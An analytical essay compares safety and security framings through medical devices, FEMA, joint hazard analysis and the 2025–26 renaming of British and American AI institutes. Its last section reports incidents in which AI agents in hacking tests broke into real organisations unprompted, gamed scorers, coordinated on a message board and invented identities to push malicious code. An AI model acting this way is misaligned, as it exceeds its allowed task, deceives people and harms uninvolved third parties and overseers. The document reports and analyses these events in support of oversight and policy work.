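Of the four cases, this one fits least well with the expectation that a broad definition of safety brings broad attention. Manufacturers already had to manage risks to patients, including the risk from a malicious person with a radio, but regulators still had to name cybersecurity before they could count on manufacturers to consider it. They first did so in guidance, which didn't have the force of law, and a law followed eight years later.

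Qi and colleagues give this history in a few sentences, so it supports only a limited conclusion. They don't say how many manufacturers neglected security before 2014 or how many changed their designs afterwards, and some may have considered security all along. The history also concerns attacks on the product, and the closest equivalent in AI is the theft or manipulation of a model. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware is more like someone who buys a medical drug to poison a neighbour, and AI developers have needed less reminding to consider that kind of misuse.

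Adding security to a safety system also created a new kind of decision. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update to protect about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States from hackers. Past updates suggested that about 0.003% of the devices might stop working completely, or about 14 if every patient had the update (465,000 × 0.00003). The FDA knew of no patient whom a hacker had harmed in this way. A doctor could therefore give a patient a rough figure for the danger of the update but not for the danger of going without it, which depended on whether anyone chose to attack.

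AI developers can repair a chatbot on their own computers, without a patient visiting a clinic, and can usually restore the old version if the repair goes wrong. Security updates are therefore much less risky for a chatbot than for a pacemaker. An AI system inside a medical device would have the same problem as the pacemaker.

### Disaster relief and terrorism

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates American disaster relief. It was an independent agency until March 2003, when the government moved it into the new Department of Homeland Security, created in response to the September 2001 attacks. In principle, the move was a sensible application of the broad view, because a family whose house has collapsed needs food, shelter and doctors whether the cause was a bomb or an earthquake.

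In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people along the Gulf coast. The federal response was slow and badly organised. Michael Brown, who led FEMA during the storm, later told a Senate committee that natural disasters had become the stepchild of the Department of Homeland Security. He thought officials would have reacted much faster to a report that terrorists had blown up one of the city's levees. Brown had lost his job over the response and had a motive to blame the department, so his account needs support from other sources.

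A month before Hurricane Katrina, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the Department of Homeland Security's grants for firefighters, police and other first responders. Nearly three of every four dollars that year went to programmes with an explicit focus on terrorism. A Senate committee later found that FEMA's relationships with state and local officials had weakened, partly because the department had moved some preparedness grants to another office. Those relationships matter in a flood because federal officials need to know whom to call in the affected state.

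The focus on terrorism was only part of what went wrong. The official inquiries also blamed poor leadership, broken communications and the failure of officials at every level of government to act on clear warnings. FEMA had faced similar criticism after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent and had spent heavily on preparing for nuclear war. A disaster agency can therefore neglect hurricanes even without a merger, if the government is more worried about an enemy attack.

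The Senate committee proposed replacing FEMA with a stronger body inside the same department, rather than separating safety and security again. In 2006 Congress kept FEMA in the department, but returned most of its preparedness work to it and gave it more protection from further reorganisation. The department still handled both safety and security, with clearer limits on how far one could take resources from the other.

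With medical devices, accidents got most of the attention and attackers were overlooked. The reverse happened at the Department of Homeland Security. Both cases suggest that when safety and security are combined, one is likely to dominate, and that which one may depend on recent history, such as the terrorist attack that led to the department's founding. An AI office could protect the weaker subject by giving it a separate budget and staff, whatever the office is called. The 2010 review of the department's risk analysis rejected a single scale for terrorism and natural disasters, which suggests that such an office could not simply calculate how much to give each subject.

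FEMA's case resembles AI most closely in terms of money and attention. The work itself is less similar, because FEMA mostly helps people after a disaster, when the cause often matters little. The cause matters more to AI developers, who do most of their work before harm occurs.

### Analysing both together

Engineers have tried to handle safety and security together one product at a time, however their organisations divide the two. In 2013 Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed "security-informed safety", in which the analyst goes through a safety case and asks how an attacker could make each part of its argument false.

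Suppose the manufacturer of a hospital painkiller pump claims that it never delivers more than 5 millilitres an hour, and offers 10,000 hours of tests as evidence. A security specialist points out that the tests apply only to the software the manufacturer tested. If an intruder can install different software, the tests are irrelevant. The manufacturer must then add evidence that the pump rejects unauthorised software, and must review the argument whenever somebody finds a new attack. The claim about the dose stays the same, but it now needs support from both safety and security experts.

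Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control rather than only as the result of broken parts. She and William Young, also of MIT, extended it to security as STPA-Sec. The analyst first identifies unacceptable losses, such as a patient's death, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as an overdose. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system.

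The analyst then considers how each command in the diagram could contribute to a loss. The software might never send the pump's "stop" command, send it when the patient still needs the drug, or send it too late. Other commands can also end too soon or last too long. The analyst asks about causes only after this step. A late "stop" could come from a blocked sensor or from an intruder delaying messages on the hospital network.

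Both causes now appear under the same failure, and one precaution may deal with both. The pump could stop automatically if it receives no message for ten seconds. But then the intruder could cut off every patient's painkiller by blocking the network for ten seconds. A joint team has a good chance of noticing this. If the teams are separate, the safety team might install the automatic stop without the security team ever hearing of it.

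Starting from losses supports the broad definition, since the analyst considers intent only at the end. But the diagram shows what an intruder could do, not whether anyone has the skill or motive to do it, so the analyst still needs a threat model to decide which attacks to spend money defending against. The analysis may also miss a loss that nobody lists at the start, such as the theft of patients' records.

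There is still little evidence that joint methods work better. Nicoletti and colleagues found that most of the formal methods they compared combined existing techniques for safety and for security, without new ways to represent how the two affect each other. Large case studies of such effects were missing. The IAEA advisory groups reported some use of safety assessment techniques for nuclear security and asked for more work on an integrated approach.

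To test fairly whether a joint team finds more hazards, researchers would have to compare its list with the combined list from separate safety and security teams, allow both sides the same number of hours, and judge how serious each extra hazard is. Suppose a safety team finds 30 hazards in a pump and a security team finds 25, with 10 on both lists, for a total of 45. A joint team that finds 40 has found more than either team alone but fewer than the two combined. If it also had twice as much time as either team, its method may have added nothing. The count could still mislead, because the 40 might include a hazard that neither of the other teams noticed, such as an automatic stop that an intruder can trigger.

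These methods also depend on knowing what the system controls. An analyst can diagram this for a pump, or for an AI agent that runs one warehouse. But a general-purpose chatbot has millions of users who connect it to things its developer has never seen. The developer can analyse its own refusals, monitoring and access controls, but each hospital or warehouse that uses the chatbot has to diagram the rest.

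## What changed when AI safety institutes took on the name of security?

In 2025 the British and American governments each removed the word "safety" from the name of their AI safety institute, less than four months apart. Both institutes kept working, so one can compare what they did before and after. This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on the dispute over definitions, but it is a poor one. Ministers changed their priorities at the same time, so any changes in the institutes' work may have nothing to do with the new names.

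### The announcement in Munich

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change".

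Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave his reasons for renaming AISI in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of the institute. He said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that an AI system is fit to use. He also expressly kept misalignment within AISI's remit, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*.

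People disagreed about whether AISI had given anything up. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in 2023, he promised it would explore risks including "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. But a spokesperson for Kyle's department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". Kyle's statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), likewise presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done. Both accounts could be true if the institute promised work on bias and then did little of it.

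The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national policies, gives a third reading, describing the new name as a sign of a *broader* mandate that covers both safety and security. The entry also dates the renaming to January, a month too early, which makes it less reliable. Still, informed people have read the same announcement as a narrowing, a widening or no change.

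### Three names in Washington

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised they would no longer hold innovators back.

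The new name contained neither "safety" nor "security", but most of the centre's duties concerned national security. It would test AI systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign systems for backdoors (hidden ways of making a system misbehave) and help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. Lutnick did not list misalignment among the risks, though "such as" allows for risks he did not name.

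FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's main role as more or less unchanged. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group had some reason for relief, since Axios had reported in February that the institute might soon lose staff.

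In 2026 the centre took a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre's duties, as listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". On paper, this is the clearest example of a change in name only.

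### A network without "safety"

The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco in November 2024, describing themselves as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety. A year later, after talks in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) adds that members wanted to emphasise joint work on testing methods.

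These reasons explain the choice of the new words better than they explain why "safety" was dropped. By then the American member had dropped "safety" from its name and the British member had replaced it with "security", while Canada still had an AI Safety Institute. A name that describes a method probably suited them all, because governments can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on what to call the danger. Tasioulas had thought that "safety" might have been chosen for its neutrality, but by 2025 it was no longer neutral enough, at least in Washington.

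The network's work does look like measurement. Its members met in Seoul to continue drawing up best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. In July 2025, when the network still had its old name, its members were running joint tests of AI agents. The tests covered fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information, a mixture of malicious use and accidents.

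### What the critics expected

The British change drew the most criticism, and its critics had different fears. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected mainly to the removal of bias from the institute's work. He said that the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed after promising to tackle them through AISI, and he could not tell whether anyone else had a plan for them. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that he also wanted research into AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

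Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations. He was partly concerned about transparency, arguing that if the government stopped asking what data companies used to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the largest internet platforms.

AISI formed a new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw this as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence. She welcomed the prospect that AISI would investigate the risks, since attackers can exploit flaws in such models and extract sensitive data from them. But she warned that superficial checks made in the name of security might pass systems that were not ready, and she wanted the evaluators to be independent of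 the industry.

In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made the objection that bears most directly on accidents. It thought AISI would limit itself to harms with a clear perpetrator and neglect systems that malfunction in power grids, water supplies or financial markets. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether it is safe. The group didn't much mind the name, and told American policymakers they could copy it as long as their institute kept working on both misuse and technical faults.

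Defenders of the new names thought they made the remit clearer. Kyle's department called AISI's mandate "crystal clear", and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said its focus had been on security from the start. A stronger argument for a narrow remit is Albergotti's complaint that no organisation could properly handle every harm from AI, which applies especially to small organisations. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, doubted that the renamings would make much difference to regulation, because he thought everything governments had done so far was largely ineffective.

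### Misalignment under a security name

The Center for AI Policy's fear is the easiest to check, and AISI's record does not support it. On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming, AISI opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the fund as covering malicious use, but also failures in healthcare, finance and energy, and ways for people to keep control of systems that act on their own. Six days later, AISI set out its plans for both misuse and loss of control, and advertised jobs in one team working on misuse and two, Control and Alignment, working on loss of control.

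The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a new research agenda in May 2025. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* noted an increasing emphasis on technical solutions, including alignment and control. The institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* says the team aims to reduce the risks from AI systems that pursue harmful courses of action on their own, outside human control. Definitions that separate safety from security would class such harm under safety.

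Funding for this work then grew. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million backed by a coalition that included the Canadian institute, Amazon and Anthropic. By February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million, and AISI was funding 60 projects. In May 2026 it published a report on whether people will find AI systems harder to oversee, and that summer its tests produced findings about agents that attack without instructions.

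AISI probably wouldn't have spent its first 18 months under the new name this way if it had abandoned work on accidents. This doesn't prove that it moved money from malicious use to misalignment, since it expanded its work on both and relied partly on outside partners to fund the alignment research.

The Center for AI Policy took "security" to refer to an adversary, which was probably a mistake, because ministers were thinking largely of national security. In DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Kyle said that alignment had been at the heart of AISI's work "since day one" and described that work as safeguarding national security. A misaligned system that might cause a disaster therefore counts as a security problem even though nobody wants the disaster. This means "security" can be stretched too, much as people complain that "safety"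 can be stretched to cover almost anything.

Work on the most dramatic accidents survived best. The AI Security Institute's listed risk areas include cyber misuse, criminal misuse, dual-use science (science that could be used to treat people or to poison them), autonomous systems, human influence and "societal resilience", which covers the effects of widespread AI use on the economy and society. A chatbot that tells one patient to take the wrong dose fits awkwardly here, because it becomes a matter of societal resilience only if enough people rely on bad advice. The Center for AI Policy was therefore too pessimistic about runaway systems, but it had more reason to worry about ordinary unreliable ones.

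AISI's record partly answers Khlaaf as well. By May 2026 its staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, so they can't have been declaring every model safe. But that evidence concerns leading companies' models in general, and doesn't show how thoroughly anyone checks a system before the armed forces use it. AISI is also exposed to industry influence. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers to see their models before release, and it depended on their goodwill under its old name too. Two of the companies behind the Alignment Project also sell AI.

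### Who took over bias

Later events have given more support to Birtwistle's fear. Kyle had assigned work on bias to other programmes in his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026, 17 months later, a new prime minister abolished that department.

The UK government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, together with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, and sent work on misinformation to the department for culture and media, according to its fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*. The fact sheet didn't mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reported that BCS, the professional body for computing, was leading a government-backed group to turn AI auditing into a recognised profession, and that it was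 still waiting that month to hear which department the group would belong to.

Work on bias may have continued. The Institute for Government, a think tank, places responsibility for AI as a whole in the Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so the programmes may have moved there. Regulators may also act on discrimination without any AI programme. But when the government reorganised, it announced where the security work was going, while the people working on assurance had to wait to learn where theirs would go.

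Kyle named another body to handle bias, as supporters of separate definitions would advise. Within a year and a half that body no longer existed, which should concern those supporters.

Supporters of the broad definition can take little comfort from the episode either. If Kyle's department was right that bias had never been a priority, then 15 months under a "safety" name and a promise from the prime minister had led to very little work on it. If the department was wrong, ministers dropped real work with one announcement. Either way, a broad remit failed to protect work on bias. It may at least have given critics a promise to quote. Birtwistle could remind ministers that they had committed to tackling these harms through AISI, while a campaigner who wants AISI to study bias today has no such promise to cite.

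### Same word dropped, different results

The American centre also lost the word "safety" from its name that year, but its 2026 was very different. It began the year well enough, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that it could see what the models could do.

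But the White House had already removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns used to work. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In August, members of Congress began to ask why.

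By November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described a tiny office with no permanent leader. Its claim that the centre had stopped publishing its research is slightly too strong. NIST's website lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and by mid-November NIST had announced new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents while developers train and test models. The centre's research blog also has an article about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Such cheating is unintended and involves no attacker, so some work on accidents continued in Washington too. Paul Christiano was still the centre's "head of AI safety" a year after the word "safety" disappeared from its name.

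| When | What happened | New name? | What changed in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The UK institute took the name "security" | Yes | Bias excluded and a crime team added. Research on misalignment continued and grew. |
| June 2025 | The US institute became CAISI | Yes | More emphasis on national security and foreign competitors. Testing continued. |
| June 2026 | The US administration stopped CAISI's model assessments from appearing | No | The public lost most of its view of the results. |
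| July 2026 | AISI moved to the Cabinet Office | No | AISI came closer to the prime minister. |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI became CAISSI | Yes | The list of duties stayed almost the same. |

Both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names, so that change can't explain why the British one grew and the American one struggled. The American centre's worst losses came while its name stayed the same. It also has much less money, receiving about $10 million a year. AISI got £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, or roughly $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. That is nearly nine times as much, though Associated Press puts the ratio at about eight and Transformer at almost six. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, and £100 million for a separate laboratory to track biological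 threats (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

The governments' priorities explain much more. British ministers wanted a body that could test other countries' models and give the UK some influence over them. The Trump administration wanted to keep decisions about powerful models near the president. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning in October 2026 to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, after what a White House official called coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people thought officials near the president might get more attention and money. Others feared the White House would alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry.

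The word "security" may still have its own effects, especially on secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter requiring discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. AISI confirmed that month that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By October, however, AISI was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

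These events fit the pattern in nuclear power, where governments guard security knowledge more closely than safety knowledge. But the British institute has "security" in its name and publishes a great deal. It released its findings on an earlier Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced the model. The American centre's assessments stopped appearing, though it has never had the word in its name. How a government thinks about a danger affects what it keeps secret, but an institute's name is a weak guide to that thinking.

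Arguing over a government institute's name therefore seems a poor way to keep it working on an unpopular subject. A minister would find it harder to undo a legal duty, or a budget reserved for that work, with a speech like the one in Munich.

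## Does the distinction hold when an AI system attacks without being told to?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

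Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. People who distinguish accidents from attacks by intent usually mean human intent, and no human intended this harm. Yet the break-in took planning, persistence and skill, which accidents don't usually involve.

### Seven hundred agents

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

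The test's designers had unintentionally included many impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. One left a request for help on a shared server, others found it, and the server became a message board.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The attackers were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, but once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part. They used leaked login details and previously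 unknown software flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copy four private collections of its code.

The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. The investigators think most of the attackers hoped to find out how the scorer worked, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. Its scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

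The agents also recognised that they were doing something OpenAI did not want. Many wrote in their chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem, that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another blocked a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it would be manipulation. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did so.

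The number of attackers is easier to trust than the account of their motives. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They warn that the model often uncritically accepted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI also agreed the scope of the investigation with them and could remove confidential details from their report.

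### An accidental attack

For Hugging Face this was an attack like any other. Intruders had entered its servers and taken its data, and for several days the company didn't know whether a criminal gang, a foreign government or anyone at all had directed them. After OpenAI came forward, Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The software developer Simon Willison called the event an "accidental cyber-attack", which classes it as both an accident and an attack.

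The two ways of distinguishing safety from security, by intent and by the direction of the harm, give different results when we compare the break-in with similar events.

| Event | By human intent | By direction of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal orders AI agents to break into Hugging Face. | Security | Safety for the agents' developer, security for Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face without orders. | Safety | Safety for OpenAI, security for Hugging Face |
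| OpenAI's agents take control of OpenAI's own servers, as they also did that month. | Safety | Hard to place: the harm falls on OpenAI, but no malicious outsider caused it |

Sorting by direction treats the criminal's attack and the attack that nobody ordered alike. This suits Hugging Face, which needs the same defenses against both. Sorting by intent moves the break-in from security to safety because of a fact that OpenAI did not discover until 20 July. Until then, anyone at Hugging Face who had to send the case to a safety or security team would reasonably, but wrongly, have chosen security.

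The intent definition could still work if an agent's aims counted as intentions. The break-in would then be a security problem, because the agents had a goal, chose a target and planned how to reach it. But most serious misalignment would also become a security problem, and if safety and security were defined separately, safety would cover little more than faults and bad advice. Google DeepMind avoids this by basing its four areas on what the system knew as well as what people wanted, which would class most of these agents as misaligned.

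### When the test was badly set up

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

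The three Claude models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. In all four of its runs, it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. Early on, it noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it later persuaded itself that everything was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

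Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software and set-up around a model. It acknowledged that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, also calls the event a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests, but an AI system wrote that explanation and it isn't the OECD's official view.

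Anthropic writes that models which kept going after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. This fits Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.7, since the company's account of Opus 4.7's four runs mentions this reasoning in only two. Although the same faulty set-up let both models reach real systems, by Google DeepMind's test Mythos 5 seems to have made a mistake, while Opus 4.7 was probably misaligned in at least some of its runs.

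In late July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to persuade the maintainers of a public software project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

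Mythos 5 had behaved similarly in two organisations' tests, which makes it harder to attribute all of this behaviour to Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular. But AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted. The term is useful because it describes what happened without classifying it as a safety or a security problem. It fits a model that was told to find a flag and attacked an uninvolved party to get it, but it fits the Hugging Face attackers less well, since some of them had stopped working on their own tasks and were helping other agents.

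### What each organisation did next

| | Its description of the event | Security measures | Changes to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An attack by an autonomous AI agent | Replaced stolen credentials, shut the agents out and went to the police | None, since it didn't control them |
| OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour and a "warning shot" | Isolated its test computers better and restricted their internet access | Locked away the research model, paused some training and began training models to stop safely |
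| Anthropic | Mainly an operational failure | Stopped its hacking tests, then planned closer monitoring and stricter checks on partners | Planned more training on how far a model should go |
| AISI | A serious security incident | Contained it within about an hour of discovery and changed how it runs tests | None, since it doesn't train them |

Each organisation described the attacks according to what it could fix. Hugging Face and AISI couldn't retrain the models, so for them the problem was mostly about access controls and monitoring. Out-Law News reports that AISI publicly said it was treating the matter as "a serious security incident", although the attacks were also "unprompted". OpenAI could change both the models and the computers, and its technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment.

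The security lessons would be much the same if a human gang had broken in. OpenAI wants several independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw doesn't give an attacker access to everything, and it wants its own AI agents to test those barriers continually. The alignment lessons are specific to models. During training, some agents had earned rewards by getting round the limits of their tasks, and OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common as training went on. Training may have taught the model to do what it later did to Hugging Face, and a firewall would not correct that.

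OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes a new rule for alarms. When the company's monitoring software detects a severe problem, it alerts both researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule applies whether a person or a model is to blame, which is sensible because half an hour is rarely enough to find out.

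OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Those steps would make sense as a response to an attack by the company's own models, but not to an ordinary break-in by outsiders.

It is too early to tell whether the changes have worked. Anthropic was cautiously hopeful because its newest model was the one that stopped, but it warned that three incidents don't make a controlled comparison. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models. In a 1 October update on the security of its own tests, AISI acknowledged that some of the work remained.

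### Carelessness and competition

Some researchers think the division into accidents and misuse was unsound long before 2026. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) argued that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and so excuses the people who should have prevented it. He also objected that "misuse" suggests someone intended the disaster, when hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little extra risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

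The law recognizes several degrees of fault between intending a harm and causing one by pure accident. A person may know that the harm will be a side effect of what they want, recklessly take a risk they know about, or negligently overlook a risk they should have seen. A harm is a pure accident only if nobody could reasonably have expected it.

The Hugging Face break-in was an accident in the sense that no person intended it, but OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. Staff who responded to an alarm on 27 June traced it to agents in a hacking test, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over the shared server. It rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests two days later, and the attack began that week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning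 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing, and failing to act on, several warning signs.

How much blame this deserves depends on who knew what. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of its response in July didn't understand the significance of the message board. If so, their failure is closer to negligence than to recklessness. But the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded, so the public largely has to rely on the company's own account. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that it wasn't running such monitoring on these tests.

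In the discussion below Krueger's post, several people defended the word "accident". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that people often blame one another for accidents. If a man drives with his eyes shut for a dare and hits a shop, the accident is his fault. The official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident also assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's paper on the four areas, thought that "accident" implies more blame than Krueger's preferred word, "structural", which suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. He gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents and blame on Boeing. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that people would then just tell developers to be more careful and overlook the pressures that make them careless.

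Those pressures are part of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural risk. For example, suppose two AI companies are each about to run a risky test. Properly checking the test environment would cost a company $30 million in delay and remove a 5% chance of doing $1 billion of damage, or $50 million on average. Each company would have to pay for all the damage it did, so the check looks worthwhile. But if only one company checks, it also loses $30 million of sales to the other.

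If its rival skips the check, a company that checks pays $60 million to avoid $50 million of damage. If its rival checks, a company that skips saves $30 million and gains $30 million of sales, but risks the same $50 million of damage. Skipping is $10 million better in both cases, so both companies skip, and each loses $50 million on average instead of the $30 million it would lose if both checked. Neither company is malicious or mistaken about the danger. Appealing to them to be more careful would change nothing, but a rule that makes both check would leave each $20 million better off.

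It is harder to show that competition caused the incidents of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but agents also got out of a test run by AISI, which sells no models and so has no market to lose. That test even began four days after OpenAI's public announcement. Inexperience with very capable agents may explain the incidents as much as competition does. Krueger was also writing about human extinction, and he asserted without proof that most of that risk is structural.

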